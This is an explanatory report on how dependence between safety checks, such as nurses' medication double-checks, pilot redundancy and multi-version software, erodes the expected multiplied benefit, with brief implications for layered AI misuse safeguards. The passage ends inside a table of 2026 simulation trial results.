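# Do Independent Double-Checks Stay Independent? Evidence from Hospitals, Cockpits and Safety Science, and What It Implies for AI Misuse Safeguards

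## What a second check is supposed to add

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before it reaches the patient. Suppose a pharmacy sends a bag of heparin, a blood thinner, to a ward, where a pump will feed it into a patient's vein over several hours. One nurse compares the bag and the pump settings with the doctor's order, and a second nurse does the same. The infusion starts only if both sign.

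A second nurse is meant to lower the miss rate, which is the share of real errors that a check fails to catch. Suppose each nurse misses one error in ten, and the second is just as likely to catch the errors the first missed as any others. Out of 1,000 infusions that contain an error, the first nurse misses 100. The second catches 90 of those, and 10 reach a patient. The two nurses together therefore have a miss rate of one in a hundred.

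Mark Graban, a consultant who writes about hospital management, does the same calculation in Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026). A miss rate of one in 20 for one nurse falls to one in 400 with two nurses and one in 8,000 with three. He thinks the expected benefit of a second check always rests on this reasoning, even when nobody states it, and that real checks almost never meet its condition of independence.

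Hospitals use a similar-looking figure that means something different. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) in the United States, describes an error rate of one in ten falling to one in 200 once a second person checks. The one in ten is how often staff make an error in the first place, and the second person catches 95 percent of those errors. This calculation multiplies an error rate by one checker's miss rate, whereas the heparin example multiplies two miss rates. The result depends heavily on the 95 percent. In ISMP's table of studies, second checks catch between 15 and 100 percent of errors, depending on the kind of error and the checklist, but WA Health's *Independent double checks*, a poster for hospital staff in Western Australia, gives the figure as "up to 95%".

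### The same sum in cockpits and airports

Engineers use the term redundancy for having more than one person, device or organization able to catch the same failure. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the modern form of the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the result that most of them gave, so that the whole could be more reliable than any of its parts. Martin Landau, a political scientist, applied the idea to organizations in 1969. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), Landau claims that reliability grows geometrically while redundancy, and so presumably its cost, grows only arithmetically.

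Multiplication also lets engineers claim a reliability that they could never measure, an advantage Downer thinks is hard to overstate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants every safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, which is too long to test a single unit. But an engineer who can show that one unit has a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period can square that probability and claim one in 100 million for a pair.

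Aviation doctors reason about pilots in the same way. Under the "1% rule", which European regulators accept and the FAA had not adopted as of 2023, a pilot may fly with up to a 1 percent chance of becoming incapacitated in the coming year. *Refreshing the “1% Rule” as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level* (Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, 2023) sets out the calculation behind it. One percent a year is roughly one in a million per hour. The rule treats the tenth of the flight closest to the ground as critical. It assumes that the second pilot has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing to take over during that tenth, and always takes over successfully during the rest of the flight. Multiplying these three numbers gives one fatal accident in a billion hours, which is the engineers' target. In *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), the pilots' union ALPA credits the second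 pilot with cutting the risk by a factor of 1,000, which matches a tenth times a hundredth.

Security agencies tend to make the claim without numbers. The US Transportation Security Administration's *Layers of Security* (2013) lists intelligence gathering, watch lists, checkpoints, dog teams and armed air marshals, describes each as able to stop an attack alone, and adds, "In combination their security value is multiplied." People often describe protection against AI misuse in similar terms, as layers that model developers, cloud platforms and other companies each run separately. There is little direct evidence on whether those layers miss the same cases, and so on whether their value multiplies in the same way.

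### What "unrelated" has to mean

Under Downer's strict definition, two elements are independent if the chance of one failing has no link of any kind to the chance of the other failing. Checks are dependent when one check's failure makes another's more likely. Dependence shows up in the conditional miss rate, which is how often a later check misses cases that an earlier check has already missed.

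Of the 1,000 faulty infusions, the second nurse would miss 100 if tested alone. If her misses fall at random, about 10 infusions will get past both nurses. If 40 get past both, her miss rate is still one in ten, but her conditional miss rate, meaning her miss rate on the infusions the first nurse missed, is four in ten. Testing each nurse separately can't reveal this difference. Finding it requires testing them as a pair, or at least giving the second nurse the cases that the first one missed.

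The 1% rule does better than most on this point because its figure is already conditional. It is the chance that the second pilot fails to take over once the first is incapacitated. The figure goes back to a 1984 simulator study in which this happened once in 400 incapacitations. The rule uses one in 100, on the reasoning that crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong. That adjustment is a judgement call (a 2004 paper gives one in 200 as its preferred figure), and taking over from an incapacitated colleague is a different job from noticing that a healthy one has made a mistake.

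Having several engines gives less protection when a single cause can stop them all. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways 747, which can fly relatively safely on one engine, flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four within minutes. Downer reports that the industry had thought a quadruple failure so improbable that it taught pilots to read the signs of one as an instrument fault. Don Norman, who writes on design and psychology, tells of another pilot who decided that his three engines could not all be failing because the chance was one in a million. That figure may have been right for three unrelated failures, but it did not account for a single cause that could stop all three engines.

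When a single cause defeats several safeguards at once, safety engineers call it a common-mode failure. Jones (2025) explains in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that adding more units cannot reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of the shared cause. Jones, who works at NASA, estimates that such causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and concludes that after two or three identical units, another one usually adds little.

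### Independent checks and primed checks

In hospitals, "independent" describes how a second check is done. The second checker doesn't know the first checker's result and hasn't been told what to expect. A check is "primed" if the first checker has shared information that could influence the second. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) used this distinction in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, for which they observed nurses in a children's hospital. Only about one in a hundred mandatory double-checks there was independent.

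Small differences in wording can move a check from one category to the other. In ISMP's example of a bad request, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, says "this is five units of insulin", and asks a colleague to check it. The colleague now knows what she is supposed to find. WA Health suggests asking whether "I have the correct medication and dose", without naming the drug or amount. That is better, though it still tells the colleague that the first nurse believes the dose is right. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, goes further and recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's verification only after finishing her own.

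In *What are we doing when we double check?*, Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) argue that no check can be fully independent. They define a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and a label. Counting pills or calculating a dose is a different activity because it produces new information, and a second person can do it without seeing the first person's answer. But a nurse comparing two sources must read one first, and she then expects the other to match. Pfeiffer and colleagues would therefore drop the term "primed check" and describe how each procedure limits the influence of expectation. They have a point about the psychology, but the term is still useful in a narrower sense, for checks in which one checker told the other what to find, because an observer on a ward can record whether that happened.

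A bigger problem is that even when two people check separately, their misses can be strongly correlated. Two nurses in separate rooms, with no contact, can both misread the same badly printed label. The multiplication rule only holds if the misses are unrelated, and separating the checkers makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### Checking together and checking in turn

Two people can check at the same time or one after the other, and the choice affects both which errors they can see and how much they influence each other.

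A common way of checking together is the read-back that Pfeiffer and colleagues describe. One nurse reads the prescription aloud while the other looks at the label, then the second reads the label back while the first looks at the prescription. Information passes in both directions, so it is difficult to keep either nurse's expectations from the other. When nurses check in turn, the first nurse's findings can influence the second nurse but not the reverse, although the first nurse still knows that someone will check after her. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a guide by a safety consultancy, adds that a gap in time lets the later checker start fresh.

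A later check can come too late to catch an error, even though all this seems to favour checking in turn. Graban retells an anonymous nurse's account from an online forum, which he could not verify. The nurse had to give insulin under the skin and a diuretic into a vein. The two vials were the same size, and she drew each drug into the syringe meant for the other. Her colleague then checked the patient, the insulin label, the order, the blood sugar and the dose, found them all correct, and signed. A whole vial of insulin went into the vein (the patient recovered). The swap had happened before the colleague arrived, and none of the items she had to check could reveal it, so she would have missed every error like that one, however careful she was. The first nurse discovered the mistake only when she went to discard the vials and saw that the diuretic vial was still full. An Australian nurse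 on the same forum described a routine in which both nurses look at the vial, say the drug and dose aloud, and watch the liquid being drawn up. The nurses prime each other, but both are watching when a swap would happen. She said that errors still occur and that the routine is extremely time consuming.

### Four ways to lose independence

Misses can become related through at least four routes.

- The first checker steers the second. A nurse who has just heard "five units" tends to see five units, whatever the syringe holds.
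- Both checkers find the same cases hard. ISMP separates random slips, such as a miscalculation, which a second person will rarely repeat, from errors that arise in the surroundings, such as a confusing package, which can mislead the second person just as it misled the first.
- Each checker makes less effort because the other exists. Graban cites the author Karen Martin, who has caught herself being less diligent with a manuscript because she knows that an editor will read it next.
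- Both checks depend on the same hidden weakness. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 that suffered a multiple engine failure after the same maintenance staff had serviced all three engines and, on each one, refitted the oil lines without the rings that stop them leaking.

Several routes can operate at once, as they could on a ward with tired staff, confusing labels and a trusted senior nurse. Counting the errors that got past both checkers won't show which route was responsible, and that matters because the remedies differ. Blinding, which means withholding the first checker's result from the second, addresses steering but doesn't fix a misleading label. Separate maintenance crews would have helped the L-1011 but would not have kept ash out of the 747's engines.

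For cases that are hard for everyone, engineers try to make the checks work in different ways. Aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite signals, in the hope that a problem with one method won't affect the others. Downer notes that experiments appear to show that differently designed backups are safer than identical ones, but the gain is smaller than full independence would bring. Designers who share an idea of normal conditions tend to be unprepared for the same abnormal ones. His example is a 20-pound swan, which will strain any engine built to handle birds under four pounds, whoever designed it.

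## How to calculate what dependence costs

The chance that two checks both miss an error equals the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second check's miss rate for errors the first has missed. This is true whether or not the checks are independent. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, write it as P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where A is the first check's failure and B is the second's. If the checks are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B).

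With a conditional miss rate of 40 percent, the two heparin nurses together miss 10 percent × 40 percent, or 4 percent, of errors. That is 30 more missed errors in every 1,000 than if their misses were unrelated. The second nurse still catches 60 of the 100 errors that the first one missed, but the hospital was counting on 90. The calculation also assumes that the first nurse's miss rate stays at 10 percent. If she checks less carefully because a colleague will follow, that rate rises and can cancel the benefit of the second check.

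### The five levels in THERP

Analysts who assess nuclear plants need a conditional rate even when nobody has measured one. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980; final edition 1983) provides a way to choose one, as part of a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). The analyst first estimates N, the chance that a person fails at a task when nothing earlier has affected it, and then picks one of five levels of dependence on the previous task. Each level has an equation that turns N into a conditional rate.

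| Dependence | Conditional miss rate | Both miss, if N = 10% | Both miss, if N = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 1.45% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 10% | 1% |

The two right-hand columns assume that both checkers have the same N. Each equation is a weighted average of N and certain failure, with certain failure weighted one twentieth at the low level, one seventh at the moderate level and one half at the high level. At the low level, it is as if a second nurse signs without looking one time in 20 when the first has missed something, and otherwise checks as well as she would alone.

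Dependence raises joint misses by a larger factor when the checkers are good. If each nurse misses 10 percent of errors, low dependence raises joint misses by less than half. If each misses 1 percent, the same level of dependence makes joint misses six times as common, because the one-in-20 chance of signing without looking doesn't shrink as the nurses improve. If training cuts each nurse's miss rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, joint misses fall a hundredfold when the checks are independent, but only about elevenfold under high dependence.

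Analysts choose a level of dependence by looking at how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. Analysts using THERP, which deals with small actions such as turning a switch, have to justify leaving dependence out. But Whaley and Kelly, writing for users of SPAR-H, a simpler method that applies THERP's model to larger tasks, want a compelling reason to include it.

Whaley and Kelly argue that failures on larger tasks are linked when people hold on to a wrong understanding of the situation. An operator who understands the plant but presses the wrong button is no more likely than usual to fail at the next task, while one who has misdiagnosed the problem will probably fail until new information changes her mind. An alarm, a shift change or even a restroom break might lead her to reconsider. A different crew may also help, but not always, because an organization's culture can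 give both crews the same wrong idea. They add that much of this guidance is new and that nobody has evaluated it for use in current risk models.

So two competent analysts could assign the same pair of nurses different dependence levels, and choosing high instead of low raises the joint miss rate from 1.45 percent to 5.5 percent. The equations are also a matter of judgement. Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the weights had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

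Yang and Park rearrange the equations to calculate the weight from an observed conditional rate, c. The weight is (c − N)/(1 − N). For the heparin nurses, that is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9, or one third, which lies between moderate and high dependence.

Yang and Park tried this on student operators who were raising the power of a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of steps, each with 12 to 16 trials, the weights ranged from 20 to 100 percent, mostly far above THERP's low and moderate levels. The evidence is weak because only one or two students failed both steps in each pair. Each student also performed both steps, so the results concern one person's successive actions, not a second checker. Yang and Park also took N from a standard table, at one in 1,000, although between 6 and 33 percent of the students failed the first step of each pair. An N that low makes almost any double failure look like dependence.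 In the pair with the lowest weight, five of 15 students failed the first step and one of those five failed the second. The weight is 20 percent with N at one in 1,000, but it would be 11 percent with N at one in ten and zero with N at one in five. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, set out a newer method in 2021. Its analysts work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. That should make their reasoning easier to follow, though they still have to judge what changed.

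### When some cases are harder than others

The same calculation works for badly printed labels, which can mislead two nurses who never meet. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 faulty infusions have an obvious error that every nurse catches. The other 500 have a badly printed label, and any nurse misses a fifth of those. Each nurse alone misses 100 of the 1,000 errors, or 10 percent, as before. But all the infusions the first nurse misses have bad labels, so the second nurse misses a fifth of them too. Twenty errors get past both nurses, so the joint miss rate is 2 percent instead of 1 percent.

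Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the general rule. If checkers are drawn at random from the same pool and work separately, their joint miss rate is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance. The variance measures how unevenly the misses are spread over the cases, and equals the average squared distance between each case's miss rate and the overall average. In the example, every case has a miss rate of either 0 or 0.2, which is 0.1 away from the average of 0.1. The variance is therefore 0.1², or 0.01, and the joint miss rate is 0.1² + 0.01 = 0.02, or 2 percent.

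Since a variance can't be negative, two checkers from the same pool can't on average do better than multiplication predicts. They match it only if every case is equally hard. At the other extreme, if everyone misses the same tenth of the cases and nobody misses the rest, the joint miss rate is 10 percent and the second checker catches nothing the first missed. An average miss rate of 10 percent is therefore compatible with any joint miss rate from 1 to 10 percent. Mild unevenness raises the joint miss rate only slightly. Eckhardt and Lee describe two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26 percent of the time, against the 25 percent that independence predicts.

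Eckhardt and Lee studied N-version programming at NASA. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer, much as in von Neumann's scheme for vacuum tubes. In one of their examples, the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. No version fails on nearly 99 percent of inputs, but up to a tenth of versions fail on each of the rest. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure rate of the majority answer below one in a billion. Because the failures are concentrated on a few inputs, it takes 17. Eckhardt and Lee made these figures up for illustration, because almost no data existed.

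They also found cases in which adding versions makes the system worse, because most versions get the same input wrong and outvote the others. Nurses don't vote. One objection is enough to stop an infusion, so adding a nurse can't make the check worse in this way. But the shortfall grows with each extra check. In the example above, 4 errors in 1,000 get past three nurses, compared with 1 if their checks were independent. This matters for AI safeguards that stack three or more layers.

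### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known experimental test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student's version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

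Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. They did so on 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence because the result was about 100 standard deviations from the number expected under it.

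Some pairs were far worse than that average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on fewer than one test in 1,000 overall, but it failed on all 323 tests that program 8 failed. Its conditional miss rate as a backup to program 8 was therefore 100 percent. Program 24, also from Irvine, failed on 260 tests and never on the same test as a Virginia program. An engineer could not have told from a good record alone which of the two Irvine programs made the better backup.

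No program had access to another's answers, so the overlap can't be explained by one program's answers influencing another's. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these shared faults tended to be obscure. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The student with the most experience in this kind of programming shared several faults with other students.

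Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and that testing may remove the faults unique to one program but leave the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike in what they still get wrong. If that carries over to people, training two nurses on the same list of known errors could lower each nurse's miss rate but make their misses more dependent.

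The experiment was limited to one small problem, no program was much longer than 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The two concluded only that the method may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it fails. According to Shryane (2003), in *Human Error in the Design of a Safety-Critical System*, combinations of versions were on average much more reliable than single programs, though the best single programs were more reliable than the worst combinations. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports, people have started generating many versions of a program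 now that language models have made code cheap to produce.

### Checkers who use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every checker finds the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in 1989, in work that Shryane summarizes. If two checkers use different methods, a case that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Their joint miss rate is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across cases. The covariance is positive if the checkers tend to struggle with the same cases and negative if they tend to struggle with different ones. When it is negative, the pair misses fewer cases than multiplication predicts. THERP has no level for this, since its conditional rate never falls below N.

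Suppose one nurse compares labels and misses 5 percent of wrong drugs and 15 percent of wrong doses. Another recalculates each dose from the patient's weight and misses 15 percent of wrong drugs and 5 percent of wrong doses. If the two kinds of error are equally common, each nurse misses 10 percent of errors overall. Together they miss 0.75 percent, which is better than the 1 percent expected if their misses were independent. Two nurses who both compare labels would miss 1.25 percent.

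Shryane looked for this effect in railware software. He planted 16 faults in a simplified signalling program and had students search for them individually. Some checked the program by reading the code, and the others tested it by operating a simulated railway. He then combined the results of every possible pair from the 85 students he kept in the analysis.

| Pair | Faults both should miss if independent | Faults both missed |
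|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 15% | 20% |
| Two testers | 24% | 29% |
| One of each | 19% | 18% |

Pairs using the same method missed more faults than multiplication predicts, and mixed pairs missed slightly fewer. Testers on their own missed 49 percent of faults, while readers missed 39 percent. Even so, a reader paired with a tester did at least as well as two readers (the small difference was not statistically significant), because readers and testers missed different kinds of faults. Readers missed 47 percent of the faults that made the railway unsafe, and testers missed 29 percent. Among faults that only stopped the railway running efficiently, readers missed 32 percent and testers missed 70 percent.

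The difference came mostly from the task. Shryane told about half the students to put 80 percent of their effort into finding safety faults and the other students to put 80 percent into efficiency faults, and found no significant effect. Pairing people with different abilities or personalities made almost no difference. On this evidence, a hospital would gain more by giving the second nurse a different way of checking than by choosing a different kind of nurse or telling her to watch for something else. But this is only one experiment, with inexperienced students on what Shryane himself calls a toy task. He also paired the students only on paper, so the experiment can't show what happens when two checkers know about each other.

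### What someone would have to measure

Researchers can directly measure how often the second check misses errors that the first one missed by planting known errors, having both people check all of them, and counting. This takes many planted errors, because only the ones that the first person misses count toward the measurement. If each nurse misses 10 percent of errors overall, the first will miss about 100 out of 1,000, and the second would be expected to miss about 10 of those 100 if the checks were independent. With 50 planted errors, the first nurse would miss about five, too few to tell whether the second misses 10 percent or 20 percent of the errors that the first one missed.

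Everyday records rarely reveal how often two checkers miss the same error. When both nurses miss an error, the chart shows two signatures, as it does for a correct infusion. The hospital discovers the error only if the patient is harmed or someone investigates for another reason.

Records of what each nurse caught can be misleading. Suppose both nurses check all 1,000 faulty infusions separately and write down every error they find, and 40 errors get past both. Both nurses will record 840 of the errors, and each will record 60 that the other missed. An analyst who assumes independence would estimate the errors nobody found as 60 × 60/840, or about four, instead of 40, because the calculation ignores the nurses' tendency to miss the same errors.

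Shryane could calculate the covariance between reading and testing exactly because he had planted the faults and knew where they all were. On a real project, engineers don't know all the faults in advance. They can sort the faults they find into types and estimate the covariance from those, but the estimate depends on how they sort them. The true figure in Shryane's experiment was −0.0127. Sorting faults by whether they affected safety or efficiency gave −0.0148, while sorting them by the signalling rule they broke gave −0.0010, which would have hidden almost all the benefit of using two methods.

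Planting errors and counting doesn't work either when failures are extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that when software must be as reliable as life-critical uses require, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

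## Medication double-checks in hospitals

Researchers can watch nurses give drugs on a working ward and afterwards compare each dose with the doctor's order. They can't plant wrong doses, because some would reach patients. Westbrook and colleagues used the observation method between April and September 2016 on nine wards of a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney. They followed 298 nurses, who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children.

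Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications shadowed the nurses and recorded each drug, its dose and how the nurses checked it. The observers could not see the patients' charts. A reviewer later compared their records with the charts and counted every departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except doses given at the wrong time. The reviewer did not know which doses two nurses had checked. A reviewer who knew, and who believed in double-checks, might have been more lenient with those doses.

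The hospital required an independent check for most drugs, and its policy included a flow chart of what each nurse should do. Nurses nearly always brought in a colleague. But of the 3,563 doses that needed a double-check, 3,296 (92.5 percent) got a primed one, in which the first nurse told the second something about what to expect, and 36 (1.0 percent) got an independent one. The other 231 (6.5 percent) got an incomplete check or none.

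A second check was optional for the remaining 1,577 doses, such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. Nurses asked for a check 416 times.

| Second check | Errors per 100 doses with it | Errors per 100 doses without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less common with a second check, after adjusting for 13 features of the patients, nurses and circumstances. The interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For required checks, it runs from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth, so Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between required checks and errors but could not rule out a useful benefit. For optional checks, the whole interval lies below 1. Potential harm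 was also lower when nurses had chosen to check, but there was no clear difference when the hospital required them to.

Seventy errors per 100 doses sounds alarming. The count includes departures that could do little harm, though, and one dose could contain several.

### What watching nurses can't settle

The result for required checks compares thousands of double-checked doses with only 231 that did not get a full double-check, and nurses did not skip those checks at random. If they mostly skipped checks on doses they thought were simple, those doses would have had fewer errors anyway, and similar error rates in the two groups could hide a real benefit. Some of the 231 doses were also partly checked, which would further reduce any difference between the groups. However, nurses probably followed the policy more closely than usual while being observed, and Westbrook and colleagues expect that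 this exaggerated any benefit.

The study included only 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether independent checking works. It also can't show how much priming matters, because the observers classed a check as primed if one nurse gave the other details at even a single step. A passing mention of the drug's name therefore counted the same as reading out the whole order.

The optional checks complicate the case against priming. Only seven of the 416 were independent, so independence can't explain why errors were less common with them. Wrong doses accounted for most of the difference, at 17.3 per 100 with a second check and 29.0 without. A nurse who asks for help because she is unsure of a dose may get a more careful answer than one who asks because she has to. Or the checks may have done nothing, and the nurses who asked for them may have been working more carefully or in easier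 conditions. They were less likely to be multitasking and more likely to be giving the drug after 6 p.m. Westbrook and colleagues could adjust for circumstances they had recorded, but not for how unsure a nurse felt.

### Why the second nurse rarely works alone

Vague policies are probably one reason double-checks are not always independent. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, used freedom of information requests to collect policies from English hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. Of the 82 policies they could analyse, 63 percent required the check to be independent, but only 26 percent explained how to do a double-check or why independence matters. They also surveyed medication safety officers, who encourage staff to report drug incidents and learn from them. Only 4 percent of the 48 who replied thought that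 checks in their trust always followed the policy. One officer was sure that second checks took place, but suspected that nurses usually ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

Clearer rules would probably help in some of these trusts, but the Sydney hospital already had them and its nurses still primed each other.

Time matters more, according to *Evaluating deviations and considerations in daily practice when double-checking high-risk medication administration* (van Stralen, van Eikenhorst and colleagues, 2024). Van Stralen and colleagues interviewed 77 nurses on ten wards in nine Dutch hospitals and compared their accounts with the national guidelines, which call for a second professional to check the drug independently at the bedside. Nurses named this as the hardest step to carry out, and the study found four versions of this check.

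- A colleague comes to the bedside, as the guidelines require, and the nurses share information to speed things up.
- The nurse gives the drug alone.
- A colleague looks in afterwards, as much as 30 minutes later.
- Nobody checks until the shift changes, when the outgoing and incoming nurses visit every patient together.

A late check may still limit the harm from a slow infusion, but it can't undo an injection. Some nurses who knew that nobody would come to the bedside signed for the bedside check in advance, while a colleague was checking the drug's preparation, so the patient's record shows a check that never happened.

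On eight of the ten wards, nurses decided whether a dose needed a second check. They considered how ill the patient was, how difficult the calculation was, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether anyone was free. Familiar drugs got fewer checks. "I am less strict with some medications we use frequently," a nurse in internal medicine told the researchers. If nurses in Sydney thought the same way, the doses that missed a required check there were probably the easier ones, so comparing them with the checked doses understates how much the checks help. Pandemic restrictions kept van Stralen and colleagues off the wards, so they relied on what nurses told them. They also asked each ward to suggest nurses with differing views, so the interviews show the range of practices but not how common each one is.

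Training doesn't help much if nobody is free to check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes a neonatal intensive care unit in Malaysia that gave its nurses feedback, lectures, posters and a standard procedure. Covert observers saw a second nurse check the dose calculation for 79 percent of doses before the programme and 5 percent a year later. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to the lack of a free second nurse and a reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues. Even with designated checkers, nurses in one emergency department told Lau, Zhou and colleagues that distraction, time pressure and a shortage of checkers at night interfered with checking (*Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care*).

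Electronic records can make double-checks less likely. In Sydney, the electronic system required two nurses to log in to sign off a check, and the odds that a required double-check was done were 28 percent lower than with paper charts.

### Seniority, habit and missing reports

Independence can also fail when both nurses have time. Some junior nurses in New Zealand hesitated to ask senior colleagues for a check because they worried about annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. These nurses are unlikely to speak up when a senior colleague's own dose looks wrong. Trust between equals can have a similar effect. In an Australian children's hospital, nurses were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in their colleagues. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it gives the least protection against mistakes by trusted nurses.

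Repetition weakens the check further. In *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, a survey of nurses who give cancer drugs, 28 percent said the check was often a superficial routine. Nearly half thought that both checkers sometimes make the same error. *Opioid Room of Horrors* reports a simulation in which hospital staff had to find planted errors and avoid hazards while giving an opioid. The median participant performed one of the double-check's seven items. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30 percent performed any other item. Staff did the double-check badly even in an exercise about drug safety, so a shortage of time on the ward can't be the only explanation.

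Nurses also tend to skip an independent check of the dose calculation, where a second person could help most. Observers in a British children's hospital found that nurses did this check in fewer than a third of cases, although they double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90 percent of the time. A calculation is easier to check independently than a label, but checking it takes longer.

Double-checking can also keep near misses from being reported, according to *Double checking* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2015), which drew on 85 interviews with health workers. Suppose a second nurse notices that a syringe holds twice the right dose. Her colleague draws up a new one, the patient gets the correct amount, and neither nurse files a report because the patient wasn't harmed. Without a report, the hospital loses evidence that the check worked and never learns that a confusing label caused the mistake,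 so the next pair of nurses will have to catch it again.

### Does an independent check catch more errors?

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* says that independent checks find more dosing errors than primed checks, citing a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues. It later reports that none of the studies in that review had analysed error rates separately for the two kinds of check, so the review can't support the claim, though the claim may be right.

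Simulations can get closer to an answer because researchers can safely plant errors in them. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single-checking or double-checking while they looked after a simulated patient. They planted a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Everyone caught the wrong vial with a double-check, compared with 54 percent with a single check. Only two of the 22 single-check pairs (9 percent) and seven of the 21 double-check pairs (33 percent) caught the wrong dose.

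Both gaps favour double-checking. If one check catches 9 percent of errors, two unrelated checks should catch about 17 percent, and the pairs did better than that on the wrong dose. But the numbers are small. If double-checking made no difference, a gap as large as two against seven would still turn up about one time in 14. Four of the single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which probably made the gap smaller. Berdot, a hospital pharmacist in Paris, wrote in a commentary on the trial that double-checking seems to be effective but needs more evaluation.

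Two thirds of the double-check pairs still gave the wrong dose. Douglass and colleagues saw that this was partly because some second nurses wrongly reassured a first nurse who had voiced a concern, and others hurried the first nurse. A nurse working alone might have acted on her doubt. It is also hard to treat the trial as a test of independence, because it compared having a second checker with not having one, and the two nurses could influence each other.

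### The 2026 trial of independent checks

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) describes a simulation trial that she and her colleagues published in March 2026. She calls it the first to test whether independence improves error detection. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations, each with two nurses. Every nurse did both single-checking and independent double-checking, in random order, with sets of drugs that contained planted errors. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 opportunities to catch an error.

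| Nurses | Errors caught by single-checking (95% interval) | Errors caught by independent double-checking (95% interval) | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% (60.9 to 71.4) | 77.7% (72.9 to 81.9) | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% (56.5 to 69.4) | 82.5% (77.0 to 86.8) | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% (63.6 to 80.7) | 67.0% (57.3 to 75.4) | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |

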